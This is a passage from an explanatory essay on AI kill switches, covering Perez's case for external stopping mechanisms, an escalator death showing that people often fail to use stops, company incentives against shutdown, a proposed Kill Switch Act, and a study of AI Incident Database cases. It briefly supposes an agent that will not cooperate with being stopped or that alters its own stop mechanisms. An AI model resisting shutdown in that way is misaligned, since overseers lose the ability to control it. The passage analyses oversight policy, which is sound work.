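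Perez concludes that regulators should require limits, set in advance, on what the agent can do, and stopping mechanisms outside the agent that work without its cooperation, rather than rely on its willingness to stop. This is the legal counterpart of a forced kill, and it is sound as long as the agent cannot alter those mechanisms.

### Will anyone use it?

Perez uses a death at a station near Boston to show that even a simple stop, which anyone is allowed to use and which is usually safe, can fail because of the people around it. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

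An AI company has additional reasons to hesitate. Shutting down a data centre interrupts service to paying customers, who may complain or sue. Vermeer points out that a company may rationally choose never to use the switch if it is not liable for the damage it could have prevented. He also sees difficulties in giving the decision to the government, because the company can usually act faster and knows more about its own model.

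DW notes that the Kill Switch Act would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill sets penalties of up to 20 million dollars a day for violating its rules on emergency orders. But a company that earns more than 7.3 billion dollars a year from a model takes in more than the maximum fine each day, so the fine alone might not persuade it to comply. The government could also ask a court to intervene, but that would take longer.

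Perez's study of past incidents suggests that a lack of authority and a lack of technology can both keep people from stopping an AI system. He had two language models from different companies independently classify about 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80 percent of the 1,213 cases that remained after sorting, nobody stopped the system. For harms such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, there was usually a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear authority to use it. For robots, vehicles and agents, the technical means to intervene were mostly missing. The exact percentages are uncertain because the database contains only reported cases and language models classified them.
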